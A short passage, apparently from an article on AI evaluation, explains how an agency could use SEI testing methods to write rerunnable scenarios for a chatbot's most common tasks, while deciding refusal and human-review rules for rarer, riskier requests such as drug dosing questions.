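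The SEI's methods can still cover part of the problem. Suppose an agency logs 10,000 requests to a chatbot and finds that 15 common tasks account for 8,000 of them. Its testers can write scenarios for those 15 tasks and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model. The other 2,000 requests remain untested and may include the most dangerous ones, such as a medic asking about the dose of an unfamiliar drug. For those, the agency has to decide what the chatbot should refuse to answer and which answers a person must check before acting.
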